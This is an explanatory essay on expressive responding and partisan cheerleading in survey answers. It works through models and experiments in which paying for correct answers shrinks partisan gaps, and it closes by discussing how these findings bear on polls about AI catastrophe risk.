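# Expressive responding and partisan cheerleading in surveys, and what they imply for questions about AI catastrophe

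## Why an answer to a factual question may not report a belief

Expressive responding means giving a survey answer that favours one's own side more than one's underlying perceptions do. Those perceptions are the remembered information and impressions that a person uses to form an answer. Political scientists study expressive responding mostly in the United States, where Democrats and Republicans often disagree even about questions that have a single correct answer.

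In 1988, Ronald Reagan, a Republican, was in his last full year as president. Interviewers for the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey of voters, asked that year whether unemployment had got better, stayed about the same or got worse since 1980. The unemployment rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) report in *You Cannot be Serious* that about 30% of strong Democrats said "better", compared with more than 80% of strong Republicans.

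For a long time, scholars mostly drew the obvious inference that most strong Democrats believed unemployment had not fallen. Since the 2000s, some have argued that the survey itself produces part of the disagreement, because people use factual questions to support their party. If they are right, the same doubt applies to newer polls whose answers nobody can check, such as polls about whether artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity.

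### Party loyalty as a perceptual screen

The older reading goes back to *The American Voter* (1960), a founding study of American elections by Angus Campbell and colleagues. The book described party loyalty as a "perceptual screen" through which a person "tends to see what is favorable to his partisan orientation". On this account, a Democrat in the 1980s who answered "worse" was honestly reporting a mistaken belief, because he had taken in less of the good economic news, trusted it less, or forgotten it sooner.

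Not everyone accepted that party loyalty screens what people perceive. The political scientist Morris Fiorina described party loyalty as a "running tally" of how well each party had performed, so that events shape loyalty at least as much as loyalty shapes people's view of events. In 1999 Alan Gerber and Donald Green went further and argued that the evidence for distorted perception was weak. They pointed out that presidential approval rises and falls together among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and by roughly the same amount.

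Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, replied that parallel movement is evidence of bias. The argument rests on Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational person revises an opinion in the light of evidence. In the simple version that Bartels uses, the new opinion is an average of the old opinion and the evidence, with each weighted by its precision (how little uncertainty surrounds it). Suppose a Democrat thinks unemployment is 8%, a Republican thinks it is 6%, and both see a report of 5.5% that they trust exactly as much as their own prior guess. The Democrat moves to 6.75% and the Republican to 5.75%. Both have moved down, but by different amounts, and the distance between them has halved. In general,

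new distance = old distance × p / (p + e),

where p is the precision of the prior opinion and e the precision of the evidence. The fraction is always below 1, so shared evidence ought to pull the parties together. If they move in parallel instead, something is holding them apart. Bartels looked for that something in panel surveys, in which interviewers return to the same people, and found that party loyalty at one interview often predicted opinions at the next, even after allowing for what the person had thought the first time.

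Partisan disagreement can reflect different values rather than bias. Gerber and Green compared political opinion to a college dormitory where half the students like Mexican food, so mixed reviews on taco day show only a difference in taste. A Republican and a Democrat might likewise see the same economic policy accurately and value it differently. Factual questions matter so much to Bartels's case because values can explain why two people disagree about whether a president did well, but not why they disagree about whether prices rose faster or slower than before.

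The annual inflation rate had dropped from 13.5% to 4.1%, yet more than half of strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse, and fewer than 8% chose the correct answer, "much better". Among strong Republicans, 13% said worse and 47% said much better. The pattern reversed in 2000, after eight years under Bill Clinton, a Democrat, when strong Republicans gave the bleaker answers to similar questions about the economy, the budget deficit and crime.

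On some of the 1988 questions, strong Democrats and strong Republicans barely disagreed. Both said that defence spending and the budget deficit had grown, and they differed only slightly about federal efforts against racial discrimination. Bartels notes that these were the only three of the ten topics on which the parties substantially disagreed about the right policy. So the parties can disagree about policy on a topic while largely agreeing about the facts. One possible explanation is that Republicans credited Reagan for the rise in defence spending and Democrats blamed him for it, so both were happy to report it.

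Bartels concluded that one could defend the view that perceptions were unbiased only with a "complicated just-so story" about the parties attaching different meanings to words like "unemployment" or "better". But his argument assumes that people tell interviewers what they believe, give or take some random error. Later researchers have challenged that assumption.

### How people put an answer together

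Doubts that survey answers report beliefs predate the research on partisanship. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) starts from the problem that people contradict themselves in surveys. When interviewers in 1980 asked the same people the same policy questions six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer twice, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Answers also depend on the order of the questions. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but the figure rose to 73% among people who had first been asked about letting American reporters into Russia.

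Zaller and Feldman's explanation is that most people have a mixture of "considerations", or reasons for leaning one way or the other, rather than a finished opinion. Many of these considerations conflict. When asked a question, a person recalls some of them, especially those that the questionnaire or recent events have made prominent, and bases an answer on that sample. The sample may differ if the question is asked again on another day.

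Their evidence concerns opinions on policy, and answers about facts may not work the same way. They presumably do not when someone has memorised the fact, but few people have memorised economic statistics. When Prior and colleagues asked Americans what share of the population lived in poverty, fewer than 3% came within one percentage point. The rest had to estimate from whatever came to mind, such as a headline, a neighbour's bad luck or a feeling about the government. The 1988 interview also gave respondents a reminder of Reagan to draw on. The questions on unemployment and inflation did not mention him, but several minutes earlier the interviewer had introduced a set of questions by recalling that he took office in January 1981 and would soon be leaving.

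Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, define a belief as the probabilities a person assigns to the possible states of the world. Someone who thinks there is a 55% chance that unemployment fell believes that it fell, but only weakly. Bullock and Lenz think such weak beliefs matter a good deal for partisan disagreement, because people with little idea of the truth have little to counter their party's influence.

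### One wrong answer, several possible causes

An imagined respondent, Ruth, is a strong Democrat living in Ohio in the autumn of 1988. She remembers a news report that unemployment was down, and her brother-in-law found a job in the spring. She also remembers a steel mill that closed a few years earlier, and she cannot stand Reagan. Weighed evenly, her memories support the answer "somewhat better", but she tells the interviewer "somewhat worse". Her answer counts as expressive responding, whatever caused it, because it is less favourable to a Republican president, and so more favourable to her side, than her underlying perceptions are.

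She may think the right answer is "better" but deliberately answer otherwise because she does not want to give Reagan credit. Deliberate misreporting, also known as partisan cheerleading, means knowingly giving an answer one thinks is false or unfounded in order to support one's side. Prior and colleagues suggest that some people do this because expressing loyalty is satisfying in itself, and others because they hope to influence public opinion. Later researchers built a formal model in which a respondent weighs the satisfaction of expressing loyalty against any reward for being right.

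Or she may have meant to answer truthfully and still got it wrong. She thinks first of the closed mill, which fits her view of Republicans, and stops there without recalling the news report. She might even skip the search and reason that a Republican president must have been bad for working people. Both are congenial inference, which means reaching a party-friendly answer on the spot through biased recall or reasoning, without intending to misreport. Prior and colleagues argue that a stronger wish to be accurate would change how a person in Ruth's position reaches her answer, because she would keep searching after the first convenient memory and trust the rule of thumb about Republicans less.

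Ruth's answer would not be expressive if her memories were different. If she had paid attention only to the stories about closures and never noticed the news report, she would remember only bad news, and "somewhat worse" would accurately report what she believed. Her partisanship would have acted as a perceptual screen, shaping that belief long before the interview. Bullock and Lenz raise a subtler possibility. Ruth might know nothing about unemployment except which party held the White House, and might sincerely think that Republicans manage the economy badly. Her honest best guess would then be "worse", so she would give the partisan answer even if she were trying to be accurate.

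The interviewer records the same answer in all of these cases, which accounts for most of the difficulty of the field, but the cause still matters. If Ruth misreports deliberately, she knows that the economy improved and can take that into account when she votes. If she reasons her way to "worse", she may well reason the same way when she votes. In that case her survey answer is a decent guide to her political judgement, though a poor guide to what she has seen and heard.

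### Measuring the partisan gap

Researchers can't observe what Ruth remembers, so they compare groups. They usually measure the partisan gap, the difference between the average Democratic and average Republican answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For the unemployment question, "much worse" counts as 0, "somewhat worse" as 0.25, "about the same" as 0.5, "somewhat better" as 0.75 and "much better" as 1.

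Suppose four Democrats answer "much better", "about the same", "somewhat worse" and "somewhat worse". Their average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.5. Four Republicans answer "much better", "somewhat better", "somewhat better" and "about the same", which averages 0.75. The partisan gap is 0.25, a quarter of the scale. Now suppose the two Democrats who answered "somewhat worse" actually perceived things as "about the same". If they had said so, the Democratic average would have been 0.625 and the gap 0.125. Half of the original gap is therefore expressive responding, and the other half is a real difference in perception.

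Before averaging over several questions, researchers recode the answers so that the same end of every scale favours the same party. Otherwise the partisan gaps on unemployment under Reagan and under Clinton would cancel out.

Bartels used a scale from −1 to +1. Converted to the 0 to 1 scale, some of the 1988 results look like this:

| Topic (what 1 stands for) | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans | Gap |
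|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment (much better) | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Inflation (much better) | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Defence spending (increased) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Budget deficit (smaller) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Both groups can be wrong, so the gap between them does not measure error. Bartels judged the correct answer on inflation to be "much better", or 1, which means strong Republicans were also too pessimistic, though less so than strong Democrats. These figures also compare only strong partisans, on questions from a single year. Bullock and Lenz cite a wider review by Gaurav Sood of the election study's factual questions about changing national conditions in presidential election years from 1988 to 2008. The average gap in that review was 15% of the scale and the median was 12%, so the 1988 unemployment question is an extreme case, which is partly why it is famous.

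Researchers cannot tell from a survey alone how much of an ordinary partisan gap is expressive. Prior and colleagues therefore offered randomly chosen respondents money for correct answers, and the gap shrank.

### From unemployment to extinction

Pollsters now ask the public about AI's potential threat to human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents said they were concerned about it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered another poll, in which about two-thirds warned of a moderate risk. The answers have begun to divide along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026.

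That 17-point difference is close to the average gap in Sood's review, though it compares ideological groups rather than parties, and shares of people rather than positions on a scale. It is ambiguous in the same way as the answers from 1988. Liberals may have seen more alarming news about AI than conservatives did, or drawn more alarming conclusions from the same news. Some may also be using the question to express something else, such as distrust of technology companies.

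Asking about concern also brings back the taco problem, because two people who both put the chance of extinction at 5% can differ over whether 5% is worth worrying about. A pollster can avoid this by asking for the chance itself, in percent, which comes close to asking for a belief in Bullock and Lenz's sense. But respondents are still not rewarded for accuracy or penalized for exaggerating in either direction. The Democrats and Republicans of 1988 answered under the same conditions, so it is reasonable to ask whether the experiments on partisans can help us interpret stated chances of an AI catastrophe. The comparison is not straightforward, because researchers can look up the unemployment rate for 1988 and pay respondents who got it right, but they can't look up the chance that AI kills everyone.

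Whether respondents can be paid for correctly predicting an AI catastrophe depends on which catastrophe they have in mind. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Other disasters called AI catastrophes would leave survivors, perhaps billions of them. Examples include an engineered epidemic that kills one person in ten and a seizure of power by AI systems that leaves most people alive. Survivors could check who predicted the disaster and pay them, if money still had value.

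Everyday wording often blurs the line between human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. "Destroy humanity" could describe a collapse with millions of survivors, while "the end of humanity" is harder to read that way. Two respondents who agree completely about the future of AI could therefore give quite different percentages because one pictured a collapse with survivors and the other pictured extinction.

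## A model of when people misreport

Ruth's dislike of Reagan inclines her to answer "worse", while her memories, weighed evenly, favour "better". If she is torn between motives like these, paying her for a correct answer should sometimes tip her towards the truth. In a pay-for-correct design, researchers pay randomly chosen respondents for each correct answer. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues modelled the respondent's choice in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2013; journal version 2015) to work out what they could learn from such a design.

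### What an answer is worth

The model covers a question with two answers, each favoring one party. Suppose the interviewer asks Ruth whether unemployment has got better or worse since 1980. The model assumes that members of both parties see "worse" as the Democratic answer and "better" as the Republican one.

Ruth can value an answer for up to three reasons. She likes to say what she believes, and the model sets the value of doing so at p(r), the chance she gives to answer r being correct. If a correct answer earns a payment, I, she expects to receive it with the same probability, which adds I × p(r). She also enjoys supporting her side. The strength of this taste for cheering is c, which can be zero or any positive number, and e(r) is 1 for her party's answer and 0 for the other. Altogether,

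value of answer r = (1 + I) × p(r) + c × e(r).

The 1 in the brackets is the value of honesty, which is how much Ruth values giving an answer she is certain is right, even when nobody pays her. Everything else is measured in that unit, so I = 1 means a payment she values just as much, which could be more or less than a dollar.

From here on, let p be the chance she gives to "worse", her party's answer, so that "better" has a chance of 1 − p. Saying "worse" is worth (1 + I)p + c to her, and saying "better" is worth (1 + I)(1 − p). She says "worse" when the former is at least as large as the latter, which rearranges to

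c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p).

Without a payment, I is 0 and the condition is c ≥ 1 − 2p, where 1 − 2p is the gap between the chances she gives the two answers. This gap measures how strongly she believes that her party's answer is wrong.

Say Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that unemployment got worse. Without a payment, she gets 0.3 + c from answering "worse" and 0.7 from answering "better", where c is her taste for cheering, so she misreports if c is at least 0.4. With a payment of 1 for a correct answer, she gets 0.6 + c from "worse" and 1.4 from "better", so the threshold rises to 0.8. If c is 0.5, she misreports when unpaid and answers truthfully when paid. But if she thinks the chance is 45%, the threshold is 0.1 without the payment and 0.2 with it, so with the same c she says "worse" in both cases.

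If she thinks "worse" is more than 50% likely to be correct, it is her honest answer. She gives it even if she has no desire to cheer, and a payment only gives her another reason to do so.

### Whom a payment moves

A payment raises the threshold by I × (1 − 2p), an increase that is large for someone confident that her party's answer is wrong and falls to zero as her belief approaches 50%. Payment therefore has little effect on the answers of people who are unsure. The last column of this table gives the payment that would stop someone whose taste for cheering is 0.5 from giving the party answer.

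| Believed chance that the party answer is correct | Threshold without payment | Threshold when I = 1 | Payment needed if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | None, since she is already truthful |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.8 | More than 0.25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 0.2 | More than 4 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 0.04 | More than 24 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | No payment is enough |

At 50%, Ruth is equally likely to earn the money with either answer. If she switched to "better", she would lose the pleasure of cheering and expect to earn no more. So if she enjoys cheering at all, she will cheer, however large the payment.

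The top row also matters because people who are nearly certain of the truth misreport only if they have a strong taste for cheering, so many of them would answer truthfully even without a payment. The people who change their answers when paid know enough for the money to matter and care enough about their party to misreport without it.

### Why a gap can survive payment

Ruth and her Republican neighbour, Walt, remember the same things. Both think there is a 30% chance that unemployment got worse, and both have a taste for cheering of 0.5. Unpaid, Ruth says "worse" and Walt says "better", so the partisan gap between them is as large as the scale allows, even though they agree about unemployment. With a payment of 1, Ruth switches to "better" and the gap disappears.

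The payment worked because Ruth and Walt shared a belief and held it firmly enough, and it would have worked even if the belief were false. If both had thought there was a 70% chance that unemployment had gotten worse, the payment would have closed the gap by moving Walt to the wrong answer, "worse".

Bullock and colleagues caution against treating every gap that survives payment as sincere disagreement. The disagreement may be sincere. If Ruth puts the chance of "worse" at 70% and Walt puts it at 30%, both are already answering honestly, and the money gives neither a reason to change. But a gap can also survive because of a strong taste for cheering. If Ruth shares Walt's 30% but her taste for cheering is 1, she keeps saying "worse" until the payment exceeds 1.5. Uncertainty can also keep the gap open. If both neighbours put the chance at 50%, they give opposite answers at any level of payment,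 although neither has a view about unemployment.

Large enough payments would overcome even a strong taste for cheering, but they wouldn't affect sincere disagreement or complete uncertainty. Bullock and colleagues added a third answer to distinguish between these two, because they imply very different things about voters.

### Paying people to admit that they don't know

In the extended model, a respondent who answers "don't know" gets a psychological benefit, V, from honestly admitting ignorance rather than giving a wrong answer, plus any payment, D, for choosing that response. Neither depends on what she believes or how much she likes to cheer.

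Bullock and colleagues illustrate this with a payment of 1 for a correct answer, a payment of 0.75 for "don't know" and a psychological benefit of 0.5. Suppose that Ruth has no idea what happened to unemployment, so p is 50%, and that her taste for cheering is 0.2. Her options are then worth:

| Payments on offer | "Worse" | "Better" | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 for a correct answer | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
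| 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for "don't know" | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

Ruth thinks "worse" and "better" are equally likely to be correct, so paying for a correct answer raises the value of both by the same amount, and she still prefers "worse". Paying for "don't know" raises the value of that answer alone. She can collect that payment without knowing the answer, and she gives up only a little partisan cheering and a 50% chance of the larger payment for a correct answer.

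The same arithmetic shows who else would take the sure payment. "Better" is worth 2 × (1 − p), which exceeds 1.25 only if p is below 0.375. A Democrat who gives her party's answer less than a 37.5% chance would therefore rather bet on the Republican answer than say "don't know", and this cut-off does not depend on her taste for cheering. "Worse" is worth 2p + c, so it beats "don't know" when c is greater than 1.25 − 2p. That comes to 0.5 when p is 0.375, and to 0.25 when p is 0.5. (The 2013 paper has a division in this last formula where its own definitions require a subtraction.)

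The payment of 0.75 for "don't know" is large relative to the payment of 1 for a correct answer because a question with two answers is easy to guess. The uncertain Ruth in the table will choose "don't know" only if it pays more than 0.7. If the question had five equally plausible answers, her party's answer would be worth only 0.6 to her, and a payment just above 0.1 would be enough. Researchers can therefore offer much less for "don't know" than for a correct answer when a question has many possible answers.

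One drawback is that the sure payment also attracts people who have an opinion. Suppose a Democrat puts the chance of "worse" at 60% and a Republican puts it at 40%, and neither wants to cheer for their party. They sincerely disagree, and their answers would still differ if the survey paid only for correct ones. But each one's best guess has an expected payoff of 1.2, so both would take 1.25 for "don't know" and the data would no longer show their disagreement. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they use "unaware" loosely, to include people who lean only slightly towards one answer. A gap that closes when "don't know" pays may therefore have included some weak but sincere disagreement as well as cheering by people who had no idea.

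### What the model takes for granted

Bullock and colleagues set the value of honesty equal to p, so a person with a weak belief gives up little by misreporting it. When Ruth thinks there is a 45% chance that "worse" is correct, answering "worse" loses her only 0.1 in honesty. A stricter person might regard any answer she thinks less likely as a lie, and mind giving it as much at 45% as at 5%. If many people are like that, uncertain respondents misreport less readily than the model implies. The result about payment would still hold, because the difference in expected earnings is I × (1 − 2p) however much a person values honesty. But that result assumes that people value a gamble at its average payoff. Someone who dislikes risk would find the sure payment for "don't know" more attractive than the model suggests.

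The restriction to two answers matters more. Ruth must either tell the truth or contradict it, whereas the real question in 1988 had five answers and allowed her to shade the truth. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2019), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to Understanding Survey Response*, analysed a related model of policy opinions in which people can answer anywhere on a scale. In one version, a respondent's discomfort grows with the square of the distance between her answer and her true view, and likewise with the square of its distance from her party's position. Her best answer is then a compromise,

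answer = (1 − β) × true view + β × party's position,

where β is the weight she puts on her party, between 0 and 1. Applied to Ruth, whose memories support "somewhat better" (0.75) and whose most partisan answer is "much worse" (0), a weight of one-third produces "about the same" (0.5) and a weight of two-thirds produces "somewhat worse" (0.25), the answer she gave.

In this version there is no threshold, and anyone who gives her party any weight shifts her answer slightly toward the party's. A partisan gap could then consist of many small exaggerations rather than a few outright reversals, and the same could be true when a question asks for a percentage. But if the first step away from a preferred answer causes the most discomfort and later steps add less, Cavaillé and colleagues find that people return to all-or-nothing answers, as in the model with two options.

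A person's taste for cheering probably also varies from question to question. In *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions*, Graham and Huber (2022) ran an experiment in which participants could choose to answer extra questions. Most participants got some expressive benefit from answering, and the benefit was greatest on matters easily connected to party politics. An estimate of c from questions about unemployment under a named president may therefore be too high for a topic with weaker ties to the parties. On some questions, perhaps including the one about defence spending in 1988, supporters of both parties can cheer by giving the same answer, so no partisan gap appears.

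Graham and Huber also found that the benefit seemed to be more internal than a matter of wanting to be heard. This gives some support to Bullock and colleagues' decision to leave the audience out of their model. *Moral Inversion* (2026) presents a model that includes an audience, in which people draw conclusions from what others publicly endorse. In its benchmark case, stronger expressive rewards make a mistaken consensus more likely and make any consensus a less reliable guide to the truth.

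The model's most doubtful assumption is that Ruth has a belief before the interviewer asks her. In the model, paying her changes only what she reports, not p. But if her answer is a congenial inference, the payment could also change p by making her think harder. Bullock and Lenz see this limitation in pay-for-correct experiments generally.

From the start, some readers preferred the interpretation that people reason carelessly about politics because they lose nothing by being wrong, and reason better once mistakes cost them money. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, a post on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan welcomed the experiments, in which small payments shrank partisan gaps, as evidence that weak incentives are a major cause of political irrationality. He conceded in a version of the post on Econlib (2013) that Bullock and colleagues never mention irrationality and think they are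 testing sincerity.

Suppose Ruth's taste for cheering is zero. When she isn't paid, she thinks only of the closed steel mill, puts the chance of "worse" at 60% and honestly says "worse". When she is offered a payment of 1, she thinks longer, remembers the news report and her brother-in-law's job, lowers the chance to 30% and honestly says "better". A researcher who assumed that she had believed 30% all along would wrongly conclude that her taste for cheering was between 0.4 and 0.8.

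## What happened when correct answers were paid for

### A prize draw and paid "don't knows"

Bullock and colleagues ran their first experiment in October 2008 as part of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large internet survey. Of the 626 participants, they analyzed the 419 who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Everyone had 20 seconds to answer each of twelve questions. Half of them, chosen at random, were also told that each correct answer would earn them an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. Ten questions were on partisan matters, such as how casualties in Iraq had changed from 2007 to 2008. The other two, on the price of gold and the date of Bangladesh's independence, were included to detect people who looked up answers.

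The main estimates use only the eight of ten partisan questions on which the group without the draw showed a statistically detectable gap between the parties. The average gap was 0.118 without the draw and 0.053 with it, or 55% smaller.

The incentive that did this was very small. An average participant had about a 1 in 100 chance of winning the prize. If a perfect score doubled that chance, it was worth an extra $2 on average, or about 17 cents a question. Bullock and colleagues infer that more than half of the partisan gap may come from people who value cheering for their party at less than 17 cents a question.

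The draw also weakened the relationship between people's answers and how they planned to vote. Without it, people whose answers were one standard deviation more favourable to the Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for Barack Obama. With it, the gap was 13 points. Unpaid answers about the economy partly measure which party people like, so they predict votes better than people's actual perceptions of the economy would.

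In the second experiment, in 2012, the researchers recruited people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed the answers of 795 partisans. Participants answered by moving a slider that covered 20% of the scale, and an answer counted as correct if the slider overlapped the true value. One group received a flat 50 cents. Another earned a randomly set rate of between 10 cents and $1 for each correct answer. A third group had the same offer but could also choose "don't know", which paid between a fifth and a third as much as a correct answer.

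The flat-fee group had a partisan gap of 0.145. Paying for correct answers reduced it to 0.058, and also paying for "don't know" reduced it to 0.028. On the question of how much unemployment had risen or fallen under George W. Bush, these gaps correspond to differences between the parties of about 0.9 percentage points with the flat fee, 0.4 with payment for correct answers and 0.2 with both payments.

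About 48% of the answers in the third group were "don't know". When that answer paid only a fifth as much as a correct one, the share was still 46%. On average, placing the slider at random would have earned just as much, so anyone who could rule out even a fifth of the scale would have earned more by guessing within the rest. Bullock and colleagues conclude that many people give partisan answers while aware that they do not know the truth. Some participants may have chosen "don't know" because they preferred a sure payment to a gamble.

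The researchers placed every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties, so each one counts as agreement, which helps explain the fall from 0.058 to 0.028. If Democrats and Republicans chose "don't know" equally often, the gap among the remaining 52% of answers was about 0.028 / 0.52, or 0.054, almost the same as when only correct answers were paid for. In that case, the people who still gave an answer disagreed about as much as before, and the extra reduction came from the roughly half of answers that were "don't know". Some of the disagreement that vanished may have been weak but sincere, as the model allows.

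### Money against a polite request

Prior and colleagues surveyed 618 people in the last weeks of the 2004 election campaign and 1,511 people in the spring of 2008. Both samples came from a panel that a survey company had recruited at random from the American population, so they represent the country better than Mechanical Turk samples do. Each survey had five questions about economic conditions, including the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. In 2004, a random group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, one group earned $2, while another received no money but read an appeal to be accurate.

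Their measure of bias counts errors. In 2008, under a Republican president, unemployment was 4.8%. A Democrat who said 8% made a congenial error, one that suited her party, and a Republican who said 8% made an uncongenial one. Bias is the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial errors, so people who are merely ignorant, and err equally in both directions, score zero. In the two surveys together, bias was 11.5 points without payment and 6.1 points with it. The rounded results for 2008 alone were:

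| Answers in 2008 | No payment or appeal | Appeal | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial errors | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Uncongenial errors | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| Bias (points) | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Respondents shown the appeal read that the government gathers statistics about the economy and that the questions had right and wrong answers. They also read, in red type, that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as possible. The appeal reduced bias about as much as paying $2 for a correct answer did, but barely changed the share of correct answers. People who read it made fewer errors in their own party's favour and more errors against their party. They seem to have corrected for their partisanship without knowing by how much they should.

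Prior and colleagues think that many partisans treat factual questions as opinion questions unless something prompts them to do otherwise. If so, telling them that the questions have right answers may be enough, which could explain why the appeal did as well as money. Respondents seem to have read the appeal, since they spent a median of 22 seconds on its screen, compared with 9 seconds on the ordinary introduction. But both the paid group and the appeal group also learned that they would see their score at the end, and the 2008 introduction for everyone else, as printed in the paper, contains no such promise. The prospect of a score may therefore explain part of the effect in both groups.

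The effects of money and the appeal may also be less similar than the estimates suggest. The estimated reductions are 6.1 points for money and 6.6 for the appeal, with standard errors (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 3.8 and 3.5, so a survey of this size could easily have missed a real difference between them. Results also varied by question. Payment clearly made answers about the price of petrol less partisan, while the appeal had no effect on them.

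The table leaves out half of the people surveyed in 2008, whose questions named the president with phrases such as "at the beginning of President Bush's first term in office". Naming him made answers somewhat more congenial and roughly halved the effect of both the money and the appeal. The evidence is weak, since chance alone would produce such a halving fairly often, but it is consistent with the idea that reminding people of the parties strengthens their urge to support their own. Prior and colleagues advise pollsters to leave such references out of factual questions.

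They also gave respondents a separate quiz about politics. Payment and the appeal made no difference among people with low scores. Among respondents who received neither, people with higher scores were more biased, which is odd if bias comes from not knowing the facts. That pattern disappeared with either payment or the appeal. One reason, according to the model in the previous section, is that a reward can only change the answers of people who have some idea of what is correct.

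Looking answers up could produce a similar fall in the partisan gap, because a Democrat and a Republican who consult the same website will give the same answer, but it would have to be very common. If 5% of each party did so and were otherwise typical, the gap would shrink by only 5%. In the 2008 prize draw, people with a chance of winning did no better on the questions about gold and Bangladesh than people without one. When Prior and colleagues dropped the slowest answers, their estimates hardly changed, and people with fast internet connections responded to the incentives much as others did. The appeal is perhaps the best evidence against cheating, because it reduced bias without making people noticeably more accurate.

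### Headlines and disputed facts

Payment closed a smaller share of the gap when researchers asked about livelier disputes than official economic statistics. In Peterson and Iyengar's *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior* (2021), participants chose a news article on a topic and then judged a factual claim about it, with or without payment for being right. The study had 2,700 participants, according to Dolan's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020), and one of the claims was that millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. Payment narrowed the partisan divide only slightly, and Peterson and Iyengar conclude that most of the disagreement is sincere. Their design may have contributed to this result, since someone who has just read a news source that favors their party has a new reason to believe the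 answer that favors it too.

Peterson and Iyengar repeated their exercise during the pandemic in *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* (2022). They analysed answers from 1,447 partisans and paid either 25 cents or $1 for each correct answer. Without payment, the parties differed by an average of 29 percentage points in how often they answered questions about COVID-19 correctly. The smaller payment raised the share of correct answers by 1 point, which could be chance, and the larger one raised it by 3. On other topics, such as immigration and voter fraud, the parties differed by 32 points without payment. The smaller payment raised accuracy on those topics by 5 points and the larger one by 4.

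Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, found a larger effect with news headlines. In four experiments, 3,364 participants judged 16 headlines, half of them true. In an earlier test, Democrats had found eight of the headlines more believable than Republicans did, and Republicans had found the other eight more believable than Democrats did. The paid group could earn $1 for getting at least 15 right, or 50 cents for 13 or 14. The researchers measured bias as the number of headlines friendly to a participant's own side that the participant rated true, minus the number of unfriendly ones rated true. In the first experiment, payment reduced this bias from 1.91 to 1.31, or 31%, and the later experiments gave similar results. The incentive was weaker than it sounds, because unpaid participants in the first experiment averaged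 about 10 correct answers and a score of 12 earned nothing.

Almost all of the change came from true headlines. Payment made people less likely to dismiss true headlines that were unwelcome to their side. In the pooled data, unpaid people accepted 37% of these and paid people accepted 52%. For true headlines that were welcome, acceptance rose from 62% to 67%. Acceptance of false headlines that flattered a person's own side was 32% without payment and 31% with it. This doesn't fit well with a simple cheerleading explanation, because people who call a flattering falsehood true just to support their party should stop when it costs them money.

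Another objection is that some paid participants may have given the answer they thought a fact-checker would give, since they knew fact-checkers had decided which answers were correct. According to the supplement to *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, only 2.6% of paid participants admitted to answering against their real beliefs for the money. But only 4.5% of the people without that incentive admitted to rating articles by whether they liked them. I would not rely on either figure, but anyone who takes the first as evidence against such guessing should also take the second as evidence against cheerleading.

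Asking for accuracy without paying for it is a better check, because it gives people no financial reason to give an answer they do not believe. In the fourth experiment, Rathje and colleagues told one group that most people value accuracy, asked them to be as accurate as possible and promised feedback. This group accepted 44% of the unwelcome true headlines, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% in the paid group. The effect on overall bias was less than half as large as that of money, and too small to distinguish from chance. So guessing what fact-checkers think is unlikely to explain the whole effect of payment, but it may explain part of it. The problem is milder for economic statistics, because the question can name the official source. Prior and colleagues, for instance, included the Bureau of Labor Statistics definition of unemployment in their question.

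Paying for correct answers can change less when nobody knows them. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, took 20 obscure findings from social science journals, rewrote them as short messages and reversed half of them. Liberals and conservatives then judged whether each message was true. Gaining 10 cents for each correct judgement and losing 10 cents for each mistake reduced the difference in belief between politically friendly and unfriendly messages by about a third. Stakes of $1.50 reduced it by about a fifth.

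In a further experiment, Stein and colleagues made it risky to call a message true. Under the strictest terms, participants gained 50 cents for accepting a true message, lost $1.50 for accepting a false one, and neither gained nor lost money for rejecting a message. Accepting a message therefore paid off on average only if they were more than 75% sure it was true. People with no real opinion should have rejected friendly and unfriendly messages alike, yet more than half of the usual partisan difference remained. In 2012, by contrast, many people answered "don't know". A likely reason is that people's political outlook makes them confident about whether a claim is true, but not about the exact level of unemployment.

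### Do larger payments do more?

If payments work by outweighing the pleasure of cheering for one's party, larger payments should close more of the partisan gap. The evidence that they do is weak. In the 2012 experiment by Bullock and colleagues, the gap was 56% smaller than in the control group when a correct answer paid 10 cents, and 80% smaller when it paid $1. But 75 cents reduced the gap less than 10 cents did, and the difference between 10 cents and $1 was only marginally significant. In the pandemic survey, the reduction didn't grow steadily with the size of the payment either. Stein and colleagues raised the payment fifteenfold and saw no greater reduction, although they had also switched to a different pool of participants. They calculate that the remaining bias cost the average participant $7.20.

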